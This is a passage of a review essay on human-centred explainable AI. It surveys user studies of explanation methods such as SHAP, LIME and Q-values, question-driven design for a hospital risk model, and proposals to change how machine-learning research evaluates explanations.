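An explanation can also mean different things to the people who build a system and the people who use it. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 crowd workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots made identical moves, and succeeded and failed identically. Only their commentary differed:

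- One gave reasons, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One announced each action, as in "I will stand still."
- One displayed five unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring. The program always chose the action with the highest.

The researchers designed the announcements and the numbers as baselines that gave no justification for the robot's behaviour, but participants valued both. Crowd workers liked the announcements because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but ranked the robot that displayed the numbers as more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot's failures. A few worked out that the highest number determined the move, but Q-values can't show why the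 program rates one action above another.

Across all five qualities that participants ranked, including understandability and confidence, the students' odds of giving the numbers a higher rank were about 2.15 times those of the crowd workers. Still, one crowd worker called the robot intelligent "because I could not understand" its output.

Ehsan and colleagues complain that developers tend to design explanations as if users were like themselves. The result contradicts that assumption, and suggests that a developer's training can make raw numbers look more informative than they are. But unlabelled Q-values are an extreme case, and participants only ranked robots in videos, so it is unclear whether the students would have relied on the numbers in practice. The students and crowd workers were similar in age and education, but may have differed in other ways besides their knowledge of AI.

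Both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons, even though its explanations were the least connected to how it made decisions. The reasons came from a program designed to produce what a person might plausibly say in the robot's place, without using the Q-values that determined its moves.

### Faulty explanations and misused ones

Explanations can fail because they are wrong about the model or because they don't suit the person or the task. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both problems with credit decisions. An explanation that cites job stability when the model never used it is unfaithful. One that lists every fact in the application, though most had no effect on the decision, is irrelevant. The paper also describes unstable explanations, as when SHAP's approximations give two different sets of important facts for the same application.

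Machine-learning researchers can test by computation whether an explanation is faithful and stable, but it is harder to test whether it is relevant, because that depends on what someone wants to know. Martens and colleagues note that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". At best, people can use SHAP scores to answer only the first question.

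The apartment formula was the model itself, so it was necessarily faithful. Anyone who looked closely could see the suspicious spike in the genuine census charts. In both cases the method worked as designed, and the problem was how people read the result or what they needed it for. More accurate attributions would not have fixed either problem. Bansal's experiment is harder to classify, because LIME only approximates a model and the handwritten explanations didn't describe one.

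An explanation method can fail at one task and succeed at another. Bansal and colleagues mention a GAM for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Medical experts who saw the model's curves became suspicious of that pattern because they were examining the whole model and knew enough medicine to recognise that something was wrong. A crowd worker judging 50 reviews, at around 17 seconds each, has neither advantage. People in the original LIME experiment used explanations to choose between two classifiers, which is closer to what the medical experts did than to checking individual recommendations.

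The four projects show what can go wrong when a method reaches users before anyone has tested how they interpret it. SHAP, for example, was already widely used when Kaur and colleagues watched people misread it. The projects don't prove that the separation between HCI and machine learning caused these failures, since well-connected researchers also make mistakes. On two of the teams, developers helped to find the limits of their own methods. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, an inventor of LIME, worked on the Bansal study, and Rich Caruana, who had worked on GAMs for medicine, worked on the Kaur study.

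### How far the results carry

Defenders of explanation methods can fairly object that most of these tasks were artificial, since participants weren't actually buying apartments or depending on a robot for food. Most were crowd workers, who have less incentive than a doctor to check an adviser's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues tried to create an incentive by paying a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which participants couldn't reach by copying a system that was right 84% of the time. Still, they warn that their results may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions.

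The objection applies less to Kaur and colleagues, who studied practising data scientists using real tools. But those participants worked with an unfamiliar dataset in a single session, and might have grown more sceptical over months of use. In the survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less eager to deploy the model, though experience correlated only weakly with doubts about the explanations or the model (−0.17 and −0.27).

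Improving accuracy is also only one reason to explain a decision. Among the participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment who judged reviews and said they had used the highlights, around 30% said the highlights helped them read faster, a benefit the experiment wasn't meant to measure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that policy makers may demand a visible model for judicial decisions so they can be sure it doesn't use race, and that field workers may need a rule simple enough to apply themselves.

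A broader survey suggests that other studies have found results like these four, but not consistently. In an expanded version of their review, covering 97 papers with user studies, Rong and colleagues report that explanations usually increase people's sense of understanding. Results were mixed for objective tests of understanding, for trust, and for how well people and AI performed together. Rong and colleagues found no improvement in how fair people thought a system was.

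They also report that interactive systems tended to have positive effects. This fits a proposal by Kaur and colleagues to design tools that allow a back-and-forth exchange, made after a data scientist in their study asked whether a tool could "follow up" on its answers. Language models have since made such tools easy to build, but in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people over-relied on bad advice more with a language-model chatbot than with a dashboard.

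Language models can also be used to explain the charts that people misread. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how such explanations affect perceived understanding and perceived trust. Judging by Kaur's survey, perceived understanding is a limited measure of success. Respondents' confidence in their understanding had a correlation of 0.49 with how accurately they read the charts, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

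Bansal and colleagues needed a system about as accurate as its users, and the language model that scored 65% on their law questions was far weaker than the models of 2026. When a system is much more accurate than the person it advises, that person will usually do best to accept its answers, so an explanation can do little to improve individual decisions. It may still matter to someone who wants to contest a decision, or to a developer looking for a flaw like the $350,000 bathroom.

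## Which agendas start from the person who needs the explanation?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers, mostly in HCI, published proposals for designing explanations around the people who use them. Several included small trials with designers or clinicians, but none of the original papers compared the decisions people made with the new explanations to those they made with ordinary ones. So it is still unclear whether following the proposals would prevent failures like the missed spike at 38.

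A hospital project shows what each proposal would mean in practice. In 2020 a team at a large technology company was working with a hospital on a model to predict which patients were at risk of an adverse event, such as an unplanned hospital stay. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) joined the team and describe its work in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. The model was a neural network trained mainly on claims to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. A doctor using it might open a record and read that the patient's risk is high. Each proposal would lead the team to build something different from the obvious explanation, a list of SHAP scores.

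### Real models that people can explore

After drawing their 2018 citation map, Abdul and colleagues proposed next steps for HCI researchers. One was to test explanations on complex models with real data. HCI researchers had already shown that explanations help users of simple models, but real data often have missing values, many variables and free text, and need more sophisticated models. Abdul and colleagues suggested taking those models from research on interpretability and fairness.

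They also wanted explanations that people can explore. They wrote that most explanations from AI researchers were static and designed as if there were a single message to convey. They recommended borrowing from the psychology of explanation and from HCI's own research on interaction design and on how people learn complex software. One idea from interaction design is feedforward, which means showing people what an action will do before they take it.

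In the hospital, the team would test its screen on the real network with real, incomplete records. The doctor could change an entry, such as the number of recent emergency visits, and see how the predicted risk changes. The team would also look for problems outside the model, because Abdul and colleagues point out that these may be why a system doesn't work. For example, the doctor needs to know if last week's blood tests never reached the model, and SHAP scores would not show that.

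Seven years later, static explanations were still predominant, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies. The survey cites two earlier reviews for this, one of which found that the most common interactive features let people call up more detail or simulate a change. But the chatbot in the loan experiment showed that more interaction is not always an improvement.

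### How people explain things to each other

In 2019 Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He concluded that human explanations are contrastive, selective and social, and that AI researchers had paid too little attention to these properties.

Explanations are contrastive because someone who asks why a thing happened usually means why it happened instead of something else. The doctor might be asking why the patient's risk is high when it was low last week, or why it is higher than that of the patient in the next bed. If both patients are 80, age can't account for the difference in risk, even if it has the highest SHAP score for each. SHAP scores explain why a patient's predicted risk differs from the average, which may not be the comparison the doctor has in mind.

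The software can't determine which comparison the doctor wants, so the doctor would need a way to choose one on the screen. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) reports interviews with people who design AI products. (This Miller is Sarah Miller of IBM.) Many of the designers were frustrated that available methods answered "why" but not "why not". One had worked on a tool for managing sales inventory. LIME could attribute a poor sales forecast to a pair of trousers being boot cut, but the designer wanted to know, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

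Explanations are selective. People pick one or two causes out of many, and favour abnormal ones. A list of two risk factors is quicker to read than a list of forty, but shortening it conflicts with the condition that SHAP scores add up to the prediction. Suppose the patient's predicted risk is 30 points above average and two factors account for 18 of them. If the doctor sees only those two, they may assume that dealing with both would bring the patient back to average, when 12 points would remain.

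Finally, explanations are social, since they are part of a conversation and depend on what the listener already believes. The hospital's screen would leave out what any doctor knows and allow follow-up questions. One of the designers at IBM and their team went further and built a system that presented evidence the way doctors do to each other. A doctor asked to justify a treatment would look for a published paper, check that its patients resembled the patient being treated, and cite its findings on the treatment.

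Miller's review covers how people explain things to each other, which doesn't prove that software should explain itself the same way. People may like human-sounding reasons that have little to do with how a system works, as they did in the robot experiment. An explanation can be contrastive, selective and social and still be false, so a team that follows Miller also needs the faithfulness tests that machine-learning researchers have developed.

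### Checking the doctor's first guess

Also in 2019, Danding Wang, one of the researchers behind the citation map, and colleagues presented *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* at CHI. They linked research on how people reason, and the errors they typically make, to features of explanations that might help. Their principles are largely for clinicians. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) quote several of them in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, including a warning to avoid "confirmation and early closure". Confirmation means looking mainly for evidence that supports an existing belief, and early closure means settling on a diagnosis too soon.

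A list of reasons for a high risk score could encourage both errors. A doctor who already suspects heart failure and sees swollen ankles at the top of the list may look no further. Wang and colleagues recommend showing attributions for several possible outcomes, comparing the patient with typical cases of each condition, and using "what if" explanations to test whether the main hypothesis is stable. The hospital's screen might show the evidence for a heart-failure admission next to the evidence for pneumonia, and let the doctor remove swollen ankles from the input to see whether heart failure is still the more likely cause.

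That design would require a model that predicts a separate risk for each condition, so the doctor's way of reasoning would affect the model as well as the display. The design would also give a busy doctor more to read.

Wang and colleagues tried out their framework by building an intensive-care diagnostic tool, which they designed with clinicians. This kind of exercise can show whether clinicians find the features sensible, but not whether they make fewer mistakes with the tool. The framework does address a real problem, because explanations often made people less wary of wrong answers in Bansal's experiment.

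### Nine types of question

Liao, Gruen and Miller started from users' questions instead of a theory of reasoning. They listed the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce, then worked out which questions each kind could answer, borrowing categories such as "why" and "what if" from earlier HCI research on intelligibility. They added questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance, which brought the total to nine types. The table applies the nine types to the risk score, with answers adapted from a guide that Liao, Pribić and colleagues published a year later.

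| Type of question | What the doctor might ask | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model work in general? | Its most important inputs, or simple rules that approximate it |
| Why | Why is this patient's risk high? | The entries that raised the prediction most (from LIME or SHAP, for example), or similar patients |
| Why not | Why isn't it low? | Typical low-risk patients for comparison |
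| What if | What if the patient stopped smoking? | The new prediction |
| How to be that | What would make the prediction low? | The changes that would do so |
| How to still be this | What could change and still leave it high? | The range of values that gives the same prediction |
| Data | Which patients did the model learn from? | The source, size and gaps of the data |
| Performance | For which patients does it work worse? | Accuracy, uncertainty and known weaknesses |
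| Output | What should I do with this score? | What the score covers and how to use it |

The researchers then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who had worked on 16 AI products between them. The interviews produced 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 124 (73%) fitted the nine types. The researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product. The remaining 24 led to new entries in the bank, such as questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what happened to other people who used it.

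The 73% does not mean existing methods answer most questions well. A question about the model's overall logic counts as covered because algorithms can produce a decision tree, but some designers thought a brief description such as "keywords matching" would be enough for their users. Designers also said that what people need from an explanation depends on what they can do next. A manager who learns that a delivery will be late because of the weather can't do anything about it, but one who learns of a smaller problem might fix it with a phone call.

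The question bank was also a response to a communication problem inside companies. Designers told the interviewers that they lacked the technical knowledge to match users' needs with available methods, and that product teams were reluctant to spend time on explanations. Liao and colleagues hoped a shared list of questions would help designers, who know why a doctor asks something, work with engineers, who know which algorithms could answer it.

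The question bank's main weakness is that its questions came from designers at one company, who were recalling or imagining what users would ask. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) has since applied and extended the bank in research with end users.

### What the hospital team built

The question-driven process that Liao, Pribić and colleagues introduced to the hospital team turns the bank into a method. It has four steps:

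1. Ask users what the system would have to answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy. Also ask why they want to know and what a good answer would look like.
2. Sort the questions into types, choose the most important types, and turn people's reasons for asking into requirements.
3. Have designers and engineers choose a method for each important type together.
4. Build a first design, check it against the requirements, and revise both the design and the underlying methods.

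Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about the model's performance. The designers at IBM, by contrast, repeatedly ranked performance last, and only three of the questions in their interviews were about what would change a prediction. Nine clinicians discussing one product are too few to show which pattern is more typical, but the difference is a good reason to ask users directly.

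For the "why" questions, the team displayed each patient's main risk factors. The guide suggested LIME or SHAP, but the team chose another feature-importance method so it could reuse code from an earlier project. For the questions about reducing risk, it used the Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for the changes to a patient's entries that would lower the predicted risk most.

The first version of that feature was nearly useless. The risk factors it suggested eliminating included a mood disorder and past emergency visits, which can't be undone. One clinician had warned in an interview that suggestions must be plausible: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." So the engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting things that can't change. With help from medical experts, the team then linked common suggestions to practical resources, such as a way to order a pneumonia vaccine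 or a programme for giving up smoking. A user's comment had led to a change in an algorithm, and citation counts would not detect this kind of contact between HCI and machine learning.

Even the repaired feature could mislead the clinicians, who wanted to know how to lower a patient's risk, because the algorithm finds what would lower the model's estimate of that risk. For example, if people who take a certain drug tend to be sicker, the model may predict a lower risk without the drug, though stopping it could be dangerous. One principle that Hughes and colleagues collected, from work by Sokol and Flach, is to tell users when an explanation isn't causal.

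The team also only partly answered the performance questions. Clinicians had asked which kinds of patients the model handled badly, but the engineers doubted that general statements about this would be reliable, so the team displayed the model's confidence in each prediction instead. Several designers in the IBM interviews had dismissed confidence scores because users couldn't tell what to do with them.

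A more basic difficulty is that people can ask for things that don't help them. Two of the team's five requirements were that the screen should let clinicians assess how reliable a particular prediction is and that it should increase their confidence to use the system. These conflict when a prediction is wrong. A placebo explanation might well satisfy the confidence requirement.

Designers tested the prototype with the same clinicians, but the final system and the last round of user research are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the screen improved anyone's decisions. The team was also unusually well equipped because it included several explainable AI researchers. A second project, on crime analytics, had completed only the first half of the process when Liao, Pribić and colleagues wrote about it.

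### Other people's experience

All of these designs concern one person looking at one screen. In 2020 Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, who both worked on the robot experiment, introduced a broader approach called human-centered XAI (HCXAI), a name since used for a series of workshops. They argued that designers should also consider users' values, relationships with other people and work settings. Abdul and colleagues had already noticed a related shift in the literature, from helping individuals trust a system to making institutions accountable for it.

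A year later, Ehsan, Riedl, Liao and several colleagues proposed social transparency, which means showing who else has acted on an AI system's output, what they did, when and why. The hospital's screen might show the doctor that a colleague sent a similar patient home in March despite a high score, because a nurse was visiting the patient daily and the model had no record of it.

Some users ask for this kind of information without prompting. One of the nine clinicians asked what had been done for patients with the same risk profile, both those who did well and those who didn't. Liao, Pribić and colleagues classified these as questions about what would change or preserve a prediction. But the clinician was asking how other patients had been treated. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not include that information, which is in the hospital's records and its staff's memories.

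Ehsan and colleagues explored social transparency by interviewing 29 people about an imagined product. Such interviews can show that people see a use for an idea, but not how they would act when using it. Notes from colleagues could spread a mistake as easily as an insight, particularly if people record their successes more often than their failures. They could also expose private information about patients, or make staff wary of explaining why they overruled the system.

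Liao and Varshney's book chapter *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) brings together much of this research, with an overview of algorithms and a selective survey of HCI work. It describes three ways human-centered research can shape the technical field: by letting users' needs determine the choice of method, by uncovering pitfalls in existing methods and informing new ones, and by supplying concepts for explanations that suit how people think. The evidence is strongest for uncovering pitfalls, which experiments such as the one with the apartment formula have done. Evidence that users' needs lead to better choices of method still comes mostly from design cases like the hospital's.

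### 330 principles

Design advice has accumulated since then. Hughes and colleagues found 35 papers published before November 2023 that proposed design principles specifically for HCXAI. After splitting up the principles that combined several ideas, they had 330, which they sorted by meaning into 43 groups.

Some of the overlapping principles repeat earlier work without acknowledging it. Hughes and colleagues mention a paper that recommends making explanations traceable but does not cite Sokol and Flach, who had already recommended this. Other papers do build on earlier work, including one that cites Miller when it recommends tailoring explanations to the user. Sorting 330 principles into 43 groups also makes them look more alike than they are, since a dozen principles about feature importance could each give different useful advice. The search missed papers that called their advice "guidelines",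 so the true number of principles is probably higher.

Conflicts between principles may be a bigger problem than repetition for a team designing an interface. According to one paper in the review, explanations should be complete, but according to another they should avoid too much detail. An explanation can't do both for a doctor who has two minutes per patient. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that designers need more guidance on which characteristics matter in which setting. In an emergency, for instance, a timely explanation may matter more than a traceable one.

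The content of the advice is also surprising for a programme named after its human focus. Hughes and colleagues found that 137 of the principles (42%) were about the explanations that algorithms generate, 54 were about human factors such as users' knowledge and biases, 51 were about the design process, and only seven were about evaluating a design with users.

Reviews that try to organize research on human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) often add new definitions or frameworks. Hughes and colleagues propose a new definition of HCXAI and ten key characteristics. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) surveys empirical studies and then proposes a framework with three stages: identifying the design goal, designing the interface and evaluating it with people. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reviews 65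 user studies and extends existing frameworks, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) proposes another, which treats explaining as a sociotechnical design process. At least 73 papers now cover such frameworks, enough that designers need help choosing one.

Researchers may write these frameworks more often than they use them. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, a 2024 survey of 53 publications, offers some support for this. Only 17% of the publications involved people both in working out what was needed and in evaluating the result, although almost every human-centered framework includes both steps.

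But companies may be using the frameworks without publishing papers about it. A designer who works through the question bank with a product team has little reason to write a paper, and may not have permission to. The lack of published uses still leaves other teams without evidence for choosing between the frameworks.

Whole frameworks are hard to test, because few hospitals would pay several teams to design the same screen. Individual features would be much easier to test. The hospital team had two versions of its suggestions for lowering risk, one from before the repair and one from after. It could have given each version to a different group of clinicians, with the same patients and some deliberately wrong predictions, and compared the groups' care plans.

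## Which agendas ask machine learning to change how it tests explanations?

Between 2021 and 2026, several groups of researchers urged the machine-learning community to change what it accepts as evidence that an explanation works. They agree that a paper should state who the explanation is for and what it should help that person do, but disagree about whether to first address the shortage of good data from people, the lack of formal definitions, or the failure to specify the decision that an explanation should improve.

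### Starting with a person and a goal

Vaughan and Wallach (2021), in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, call a system intelligible if the people with a stake in it can understand and monitor it well enough to achieve their own goals. By that definition, whether a method is intelligible depends on the person and their goal. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change, but that information is little use to a data scientist looking for a bug.

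Vaughan and Wallach want researchers to find out who needs to understand the system and why, and then to state a hypothesis about those people that an experiment could refute. "Explanations increase trust" is too vague. A testable version would be that loan officers who see the explanation overrule more of the model's mistakes than officers who don't. Both researchers had worked on the apartment-price and census experiments, in which common assumptions about explanations failed, so they have good reason to distrust a developer's intuition about what people will find clear.

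An explanation that succeeds by this standard can reduce trust in a system. Vaughan and Wallach describe a system for evaluating teachers that relied only on students' test scores. An explanation that made this clear could have rightly led school administrators to trust the system less.

Sometimes it is more useful to explain a model's pattern of errors than the model itself. One error-analysis tool showed that a commercial gender classifier did especially badly on women with short hair who wore no make-up and weren't smiling. A customer deciding whether to buy the classifier would learn more from that than from a heat map of any one photograph.

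Vaughan and Wallach also reject the idea that this research is a subfield of machine learning, and want HCI researchers involved throughout. This is partly because few people have the training to run a good user study alone. Such a study has to separate the effects of the model, the explanation method and the software that displays the explanation, and has to be realistic without exhausting its participants.

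What their chapter lacks is a way to tell, before running such a study, how much an explanation could possibly help.

### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose an agenda based on decision theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Researchers must first write down the actions a person can take, the fact unknown to that person when choosing, and a payoff for each combination of the two. The value of an explanation is then the amount it adds to the average payoff.

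Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores a fixed value in between, here 0.5. In an invented case, 40 of 100 patients have the disease. A scan looks suspicious in 40 of the 100, and 32 of those 40 have the disease.

| Who decides | Patients biopsied | Of these, ill | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
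| Someone who can't tell the patients apart | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 40 | 24 | 0.54 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 40 | 26 | 0.56 |
| A perfectly rational agent with the scans | 40 | 32 | 0.62 |

Someone who can't tell the patients apart does best by skipping every biopsy, because testing everyone would pay only 0.40. The rational agent tests the 40 suspicious cases and earns (32 × 1 + 8 × 0 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.62. In general, the best average payoff from a source of information V is

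R(V) = Σ p(v) × maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]

The sum is over every value v that V can take, such as a suspicious or a clear scan, and p(v) is how often v occurs. For each v, the agent picks the action a with the highest expected payoff u, given what v implies about the unknown fact s.

Guo and colleagues use these payoffs to define three values:

- The theoretical value is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12, the most that anyone could gain from the information about individual patients. If this is tiny, the researchers have picked a task on which no explanation can do much.
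- The human-complementary value is 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08, the part of that gain that doctors don't already achieve. Strictly, the 0.54 is what a rational agent could earn from seeing only the doctors' decisions, but here the agent could do no better than copy them.
- The behavioural value is 0.56 − 0.54 = 0.02, the improvement in an experiment that gives the explanation to some doctors and not to others.

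A gain of 0.02 looks negligible by itself. Next to 0.08, it means the explanation delivered a quarter of the improvement that was available.

LIME and SHAP scores give the rational agent no new information, because software computes them from the patient's data and the model's output, and the agent already has both and knows exactly how they relate to the disease. Guo and colleagues prove this with a 1950s theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Such explanations therefore help only because people fail to use all the information in front of them. But the proof assumes knowledge that no real doctor has, so it sets an upper limit on performance and is not an argument against explaining.

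Bansal's finding that explanations added little on beer and book reviews is weaker evidence against explanations in general than it first appears. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data using the framework, they found that most of the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They write that their method would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study.

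Applying the method is harder than the biopsy example suggests. Payoffs are often unclear, since doctors may weigh a missed disease differently in young and old patients. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the worst case over a whole family of payoff rules. Images are also a problem because every chest X-ray is unique, so a naive calculation would let the rational agent memorise the answers and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, and anyone who then tests people should show them the grouped information too. On real hospital records, the method also gave a theoretical value of about 0.12, but a rule-based program that read radiology reports stood in for the doctors.

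A deeper objection is that people may be owed an explanation even if it improves no decision. Readers raised versions of this when Jessica Hullman described the framework on a statistics blog, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* One imagined a loan officer who learns that the model rejected a transgender applicant for having less job security and approves the loan out of principle. If the payoff counts only repayment, the explanation has made the decision worse. Another pointed out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to rely on a system that gives no reasons, however accurate it is. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the stated payoff leaves out something people value, but added that exploring such cases is not what makes most vague papers on explainable AI vague.

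### Better user studies, and credit for them

In a 2025 ICML paper, Pičulin and colleagues argue that explainable AI exists to meet society's needs, so user studies are key to knowing whether a method has any value. They call for higher methodological standards in user studies, more appreciation of good studies within the AI community, and less reliance on functional evaluation.

Guidance on standards already exists, including practical guidelines that Rong and colleagues drew from their review. Placebos show how much the standards matter. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, highlighting words with LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Without the random group, a reader would have credited LIME with all 10 points, but the margins of error overlap, so its real contribution could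 be small.

The request for more appreciation may matter most, because it concerns what researchers gain from running a user study. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes one with professional fraud analysts. The researchers worked with Feedzai, a financial start-up, and used past online transactions whose outcomes they knew. They compared the analysts' performance with several kinds of explanation against a baseline, and the popular explanations did not improve the analysts' decisions. That result would be useful to a company about to buy explanation software, but a conference reviewer looking for a new method might see a lot of slow, difficult work that produced nothing.

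Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11% of recent machine-learning papers on explanation claimed to include a user study. They suspect that cost and delay discourage researchers from running one. They too want reviewers to treat evaluation design as a contribution in its own right.

### What a computed test can catch

The call for less functional evaluation is harder to accept in full. Suppose a lender's model rejects people because of their postcode, but the explanation gives low income as the reason. A program that varies the income would expose the mistake. Asking the applicant or the loan officer whether they approve of the explanation couldn't, because they don't know what the model does.

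The program's test is also cheap, and another laboratory can repeat it exactly. Nauta and colleagues quote a complaint that the results of user studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable". They add that people's opinions of an explanation can get mixed up with their opinions of the model.

Faithfulness matters to readers up to a point. In a 2026 experiment, 200 people tried to predict an AI system's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Their predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than with fully correct explanations, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants achieved high accuracy. A method whose explanations are badly wrong can therefore do harm, but raising a method's faithfulness score by a few points may make no difference to readers.

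The reformers disagree about whether an explanation has to be faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues think faithfulness is necessary in most cases, but not, for example, when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular answer. Guo and colleagues think it is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. The random highlights are a good test of the two positions because they helped people spot fake reviews, and so have behavioural value, but describe nothing about the model.

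Stating the task removes much of this disagreement. If a loan officer only wants to pick the loans that will be repaid, any explanation that improves those picks is useful, even an unfaithful one. But an auditor checking whether the model uses gender is asking about the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation may lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Four missing foundations

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before agreeing on what they should achieve. Their criticism covers definitions, properties, evaluations and applications, which they treat as connected problems, any of which researchers can start with.

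Only about 11% of the papers they analysed formally defined what it means to explain or interpret a model. Even feature attribution, one of the most familiar types of explanation, has no agreed definition. SHAP has an exact formula, but other methods compute different scores, and there is no agreed basis for deciding which a user should want. The methods' settings add more ambiguity. Someone running LIME on the refused loan must decide how similar an altered application must be to count as close, and nobody has spelled out what that choice means for the explanation. Counterfactuals are better defined, because "the smallest change that would alter the prediction" is a target that a program can check.

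In these agendas, a property is something an explanation must have to serve its purpose, such as faithfulness. Tests of faithfulness measure different things. Some scramble the model, some alter the input, and some retrain the model without the supposedly important features, so a method can pass one and fail another. A method that passes them all may still not be useful. For example, a heat map may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already seen on a mammogram, but add nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next.

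Researchers improve the computed scores they use to evaluate explanations without checking whether a better score helps anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating each measure as a hypothesis about a particular task. For example, machine-learning and HCI researchers could test together whether loan officers catch more errors when explanations are more stable, meaning that similar applications get similar explanations. If so, later researchers could use the stability score for that task instead of repeating the test. This is the paper's most promising idea for connecting the two communities, since each would get something it needs from the other. Researchers would have to recheck the score for every new task, and probably again once they had started designing methods to score well on it.

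In applications, most explanations don't give readers a way to act on them. A developer who sees a flaw can retrain the model, but a doctor can't and might instead want to impose a rule that the model must obey. HCI researchers have long treated explanation and control as parts of the same design problem, while machine-learning researchers have yet to build the software that would turn a doctor's objection into a change in the model. The hospital team's engineers did this by hand when they stopped the algorithm from suggesting impossible changes.

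### What 34 users of these methods reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used or studied explanation methods. Twenty had wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug or improve a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. (Respondents could choose several answers to each question.)

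Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because of the rigorous research behind it.

Their ways of checking whether the explanations were correct were mostly informal:

| How they checked | Respondents out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 15 |
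| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but it matched their expectations | 5 |
| Did not check, and weren't sure | 3 |

The most common check can't distinguish a faithful explanation from one that only sounds right to an expert. There are also few user studies, considering that 17 respondents were producing explanations for experts outside machine learning and 10 for non-experts. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and 13 struggled to fit the method into their existing work.

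Even so, 15 said the methods had helped significantly and another 11 moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that the data scientists in Kaur's study were enthusiastic about tools they misread. The sample is also mostly academic, with 24 respondents from universities and six from industry, so it is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. The data don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that practitioners ignore computed measures because nobody has proved them relevant. About a third of the respondents did use such measures, and the researchers didn't ask the others why they hadn't.

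Nine more people had used only interpretable models. Seven of them reported significant help and two reported moderate help. The group is tiny, but its members didn't face the risk of an explanation misdescribing the model, because an interpretable model is its own explanation.

### Can the foundations come later?

To put their argument into practice, Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for authors:

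1. Does the paper define its goal precisely, including the use and the people it has in mind?
2. Could an experiment prove the main claim wrong?
3. Does the paper test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
5. Did the researchers test the method with its intended users in the intended setting, or at least with a measure already validated for that task?

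In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026), one of the paper's authors, admits that the team's own papers don't necessarily meet all five criteria, and doesn't consider a paper bad for missing some, except for the second. Srinivas advises authors to consider removing claims that are hard to test. An author can easily claim to meet such criteria in a sentence or two, so the list will change little unless reviewers ask for evidence.

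Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that many existing methods are broken, so building a theory on them would waste time. They reply that foundations can also be goals and tests that future methods must meet, not only theorems about existing ones. They also respond to the view that quick experiments give practitioners something useful now, while foundations may take years. They accept that quick experiments are attractive in applied work but think relying on them is shortsighted, because clear principles would save researchers from dead ends.

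The more serious challenge is that deep learning methods worked long before any theory explained why, and explainable AI might follow the same path. The researchers think this unlikely because deep learning had a clear measure of progress, which was whether a new network made better predictions, and there is no comparable way to tell whether explanations have improved.

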